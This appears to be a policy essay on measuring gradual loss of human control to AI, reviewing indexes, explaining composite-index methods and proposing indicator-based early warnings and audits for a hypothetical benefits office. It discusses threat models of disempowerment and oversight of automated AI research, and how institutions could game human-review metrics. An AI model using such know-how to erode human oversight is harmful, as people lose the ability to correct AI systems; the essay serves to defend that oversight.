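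*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the power that technology companies, governments, academia and civil society have over one another. For each pair, the index would record what resources one group has, how it uses them, which of the other group's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each side loses in the process. For example, a technology company can use its money to fund university research. The index is still a framework, and Kim and colleagues want a panel drawn from all four groups to choose the indicators and data sources using the Delphi method. Even a finished index could miss some losses of collective control, because it would measure power over others, and people can lose control without anyone gaining it.

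RAND's proposals are closer to the decisions themselves. Moon and Boudreaux would set their minimum levels of human participation for each high-stakes domain, depending on what legitimacy and reversibility require there. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the human share of decisive coalitions to the AI risks it measures. In June 2026, Boudreaux told RAND that his team was still developing its agency audits. These would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as existing tests assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Auditing a model isn't enough to establish how it will affect decisions, since one office may use it to draft letters and another to refuse claims.

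The *Tracking AI Influence* website already collects metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, along with news about gradual disempowerment. thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve* (2026), a small public project, combines data on nine areas, including content moderation, lending and hiring, into a score out of 100. The score was 45.8 in the second quarter of 2026, up 8.1 points since 2025. It estimates how much influence AI has and how much work people delegate to it, so useful delegation raises it as much as a loss of control would.

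Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) projects that human control will end in December 2031. That is a month later than previously projected, because the index, though it rose to 40.5 out of 100, was rising more slowly. The date is falsely precise, since nobody has established what score would correspond to the end of human control.

More careful indexes leave out the most relevant quantities. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compares what countries have done to govern AI, and independent reviewers checked its statistics. But it records whether measures exist, not whether they work, so a country could score well for an oversight law that its agencies ignore. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes people's capacity to override automated systems central to its theory, but its global dataset does not measure that capacity directly. The paper suggests that future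 studies look at documented override procedures, appeal mechanisms and whether staff are competent to audit a system.

### How to build a composite index

A composite index turns several indicators into one score. The standard guide is a 2008 handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Kim and colleagues summarise as ten steps:

1. Develop a theory of what the index should measure.
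2. Select the data.
3. Estimate missing values.
4. Analyse how the indicators relate to one another, since two that always move together may count the same thing twice.
5. Normalise the indicators, which means putting them on a common scale.
6. Choose weights and combine the indicators.
7. Test how much the result changes under other reasonable choices.
8. Go back to the data to see which indicators drive the score.
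9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results visually.

Kim and colleagues have taken only the first step. The later steps involve choices that can change the result even with the same data.

The method used to combine the indicators can change which office ranks higher. Suppose a benefits office scores 0.9 for decisions with an accountable human, 0.9 for contestability and 0.1 for ease of exit. Its ordinary average is 0.63, but its geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 0.43. A second office that scores 0.6 on everything gets 0.60 by either method, so it ranks below the first office on the ordinary average and well above it on the geometric mean.

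The choice of average determines whether easy appeals can make up for having no way out. With the ordinary average, a gain of 0.1 in contestability cancels a loss of 0.1 in ease of exit. With the geometric mean, if ease of exit halved to 0.05, another score would have to double to compensate, which a score of 0.9 can't do. The geometric mean seems closer to how control works, because an office has less reason to keep granting appeals when people can't go elsewhere. But it falls to zero if any score is zero. Austria's automatic family allowance has no competitor, so it could score zero overall despite working well and remaining under parliament's control.

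The choice of weights can matter just as much. If ease of exit counts for half of the ordinary average, the first office's score drops from 0.63 to 0.50, below the second's.

Normalisation can create a trend where none exists. Suppose an office corrects 45% of confirmed faults in its rules within a year, and the index gives 0 to the worst office and 1 to the best. If the offices' correction rates range from 40% to 60%, this office scores 0.25. If a new office that corrects none joins the index, the first office's score rises to 0.75, although its correction rate is still 45%. Fixing both ends of the scale in advance prevents this.

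The easiest way to exploit the index may be to leave data out. If the first office stopped reporting exit costs and the index averaged the remaining indicators, the office's score would rise from 0.63 to 0.90. It would be safer to publish the range of possible scores, here 0.60 to 0.93, and to treat a missing figure as a reason to investigate.

### A warning based on divergence

An early warning should track both individual choice and collective control in the same institution, and flag a lasting divergence between them. If a benefits office cuts its opening hours and ignores complaints about its rules, claimants will probably notice without an indicator. They are less likely to notice that complaints are being ignored if their own options are improving.

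An early warning can combine the indicators by checking whether options have risen while indicators of collective control have passed levels set in advance. It should not subtract one from the other, because neither options nor collective control has an agreed measure on a single scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out the same problem with the gap it defines between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it.

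The table shows how this might work for an imaginary benefits office. The first row measures individual options by how often the office grants a claimant's request for a different payment date, appointment time or form of contact. The last row uses reversal capacity because claimants usually can't get the benefit anywhere else.

| Measure | Baseline | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
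| Claimants' requests granted | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | None |
| Decisions with an accountable human | 60% | 50% | 38% | 30% | Below 40% |
| Age of oldest unresolved warning about a rule | 3 months | 8 months | 20 months | 32 months | Over 12 months |
| Time staff could run the service by hand | 95 weeks | 80 weeks | 65 weeks | 50 weeks | 80 weeks or less |

Under one possible rule, the office would trigger a warning if claimants' options are above the baseline and at least two of the three other measures have passed their warning levels for two years in a row. This office would trigger it at the end of Year 3.

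The baseline should come from before the office automates and ideally cover at least two years, so that one unusual year doesn't distort it. If the software is already running, an auditor could sample old files or use a similar office that hasn't adopted it. The office could count accountable decisions every three months and test its reversal capacity twice a year. It also needs to keep a running log of unresolved warnings, including those in confidential legal advice, because the earliest warning in the Robodebt case appeared there.

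The office can do the counting, but a national audit office should set the definitions and test the reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies track how AI affects oversight of their research, that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, and that outside researchers estimate what they can from public sources.

Voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough for an early warning. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Almost none acknowledged that AI could concentrate power. Companies may do more or less about a risk than their documents suggest, so these figures are weak evidence of how they manage it. Compulsory reporting can also change behaviour. The paper cites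 research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report emissions.

### What happens when the warning goes off

A warning level has little effect unless someone has to act when an institution passes it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how far they have automated their research, but that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

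Bodkin and colleagues propose a test with consequences fixed in advance. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. A benefits office could adopt a similar rule that barred it from automating more decisions until it had dealt with a warning.

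Precise levels may capture only part of the danger. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher warned that making a red line more specific weakens its connection to the underlying risk. Having several levels would help. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) draws one of its indicators from guidance that organisations should define several tiers of risk below the intolerable one. In the benefits office, a fall to 50% of decisions with an accountable human might require an explanation to parliament, and a fall below 40% might require an outside investigation.

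False alarms would be common if harmful losses of control are rare. If a government monitored 1,000 services and 20 of them were losing control, a single year's reading that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones. Requiring the same result two years in a row would leave about 13 correct warnings and 10 false ones if the errors were random. But many errors would not be random, because a harmless service like Austria's family allowance might be wrongly flagged every year. A warning should therefore be used only to start an investigation.

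### How the warning could fail

An organisation under pressure to raise the share of its decisions made by people can add reviewers. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year and people consider 4,000 of them. Five clerks who each clear 400 cases a day could sign off the other 6,000 in three days, raising the reported share from 40% to 100%.

The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and that reviewers need the information and independence to reach their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that they also need permission and practical power to act on it in the time available. (Crick is chief scientific adviser to a British government department but was writing in a personal capacity.)

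Seeded errors make this kind of gaming less rewarding. If the original reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors and the new clerks catch 10%, the auditor can weight each group's cases by its catch rate. The office's score then rises from 32% to 38%, instead of from 40% to 100%. This works only if the office doesn't know which cases contain the seeded errors.

A change in definition can look like a trend. When thinkwright improves its scoring rules, it may recalculate earlier points on its curve, but it keeps the old versions so that others can check them. An agency could go further and publish both versions for a year. If an office's share of human decisions is 50% under the old definition and 26% under the new one, and the new figure is 24% a year later, the share has actually fallen by 2 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 50% and the 24% would think it had roughly halved.

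National averages can hide the loss of one critical system. Suppose a country scores the reversal capacity of 100 services, and all of them start at 0.80. If 99 improve to 0.82 while the electricity grid falls to zero, the average rises to 0.81. A government should therefore list its critical systems in advance and report on each one separately. As one way to protect commercial secrets, Chan and colleagues suggest giving governments only industry-wide totals, which conflicts with separate reporting. An auditor with confidential access to each company's figures could resolve the conflict.

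AI research may be a critical system of this kind, because it employs few people but shapes the systems that everyone else uses. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. National statistics on AI at work would barely show this.

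The most serious failure is a warning that comes too late. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over decisions does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, which also requires the loss of any realistic way to restore human influence. Reversal capacity therefore needs a warning level with enough time built in to respond:

warning level = minimum needed + yearly loss × years needed to respond

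The imaginary office would need 50 weeks to replace its software, so its staff must be able to run the service by hand for at least that long. It loses 15 weeks of this capacity a year, and would take a year to confirm the problem and another to train more staff. The warning level is therefore 50 + 15 × 2, or 80 weeks, which the office reaches in Year 1. If it responds then, it will still have 50 weeks when the new staff are ready, but if it waits for the divergence warning at the end of Year 3, it will be down to 20. Action should therefore begin when reversal capacity reaches the warning level, without waiting for a second year or a second indicator.

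The formula assumes a steady loss, but a single round of redundancies could remove most of the capacity at once. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people's growing mental dependence on AI could be an earlier warning sign. The evidence so far is self-reported, and the post calls for experiments that follow people over time to test whether they can still challenge AI's output and work without it.

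### One score or several?

The best argument for a single score is that people pay attention to it. Kim and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, which helped shift economic policy beyond income alone, and to the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration that US officials use when judging whether a merger threatens competition. But the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index summarises only one kind of data, companies' market shares. An index of collective control would have to combine staff skills, appeals and unresolved legal advice, and nobody has agreed how to weight them. Kim and colleagues reject a single number for an organisation's total power and would instead publish a detailed profile of each group.

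Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research alone, because each has weaknesses that others can offset. For example, they would worry more if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in its work. Averaging the metrics can hide such a combination, but a rule like the benefits office's can detect it directly.

A small set of separate indicators is therefore a better early warning than a combined index. A parliamentary committee can follow four figures and see from them what needs fixing. For example, a minister who learns that staff could run a service by hand for 65 weeks, down from 80, can hire and train people. With only an index that had fallen from 0.61 to 0.57, the minister would first have to ask what it was made of.
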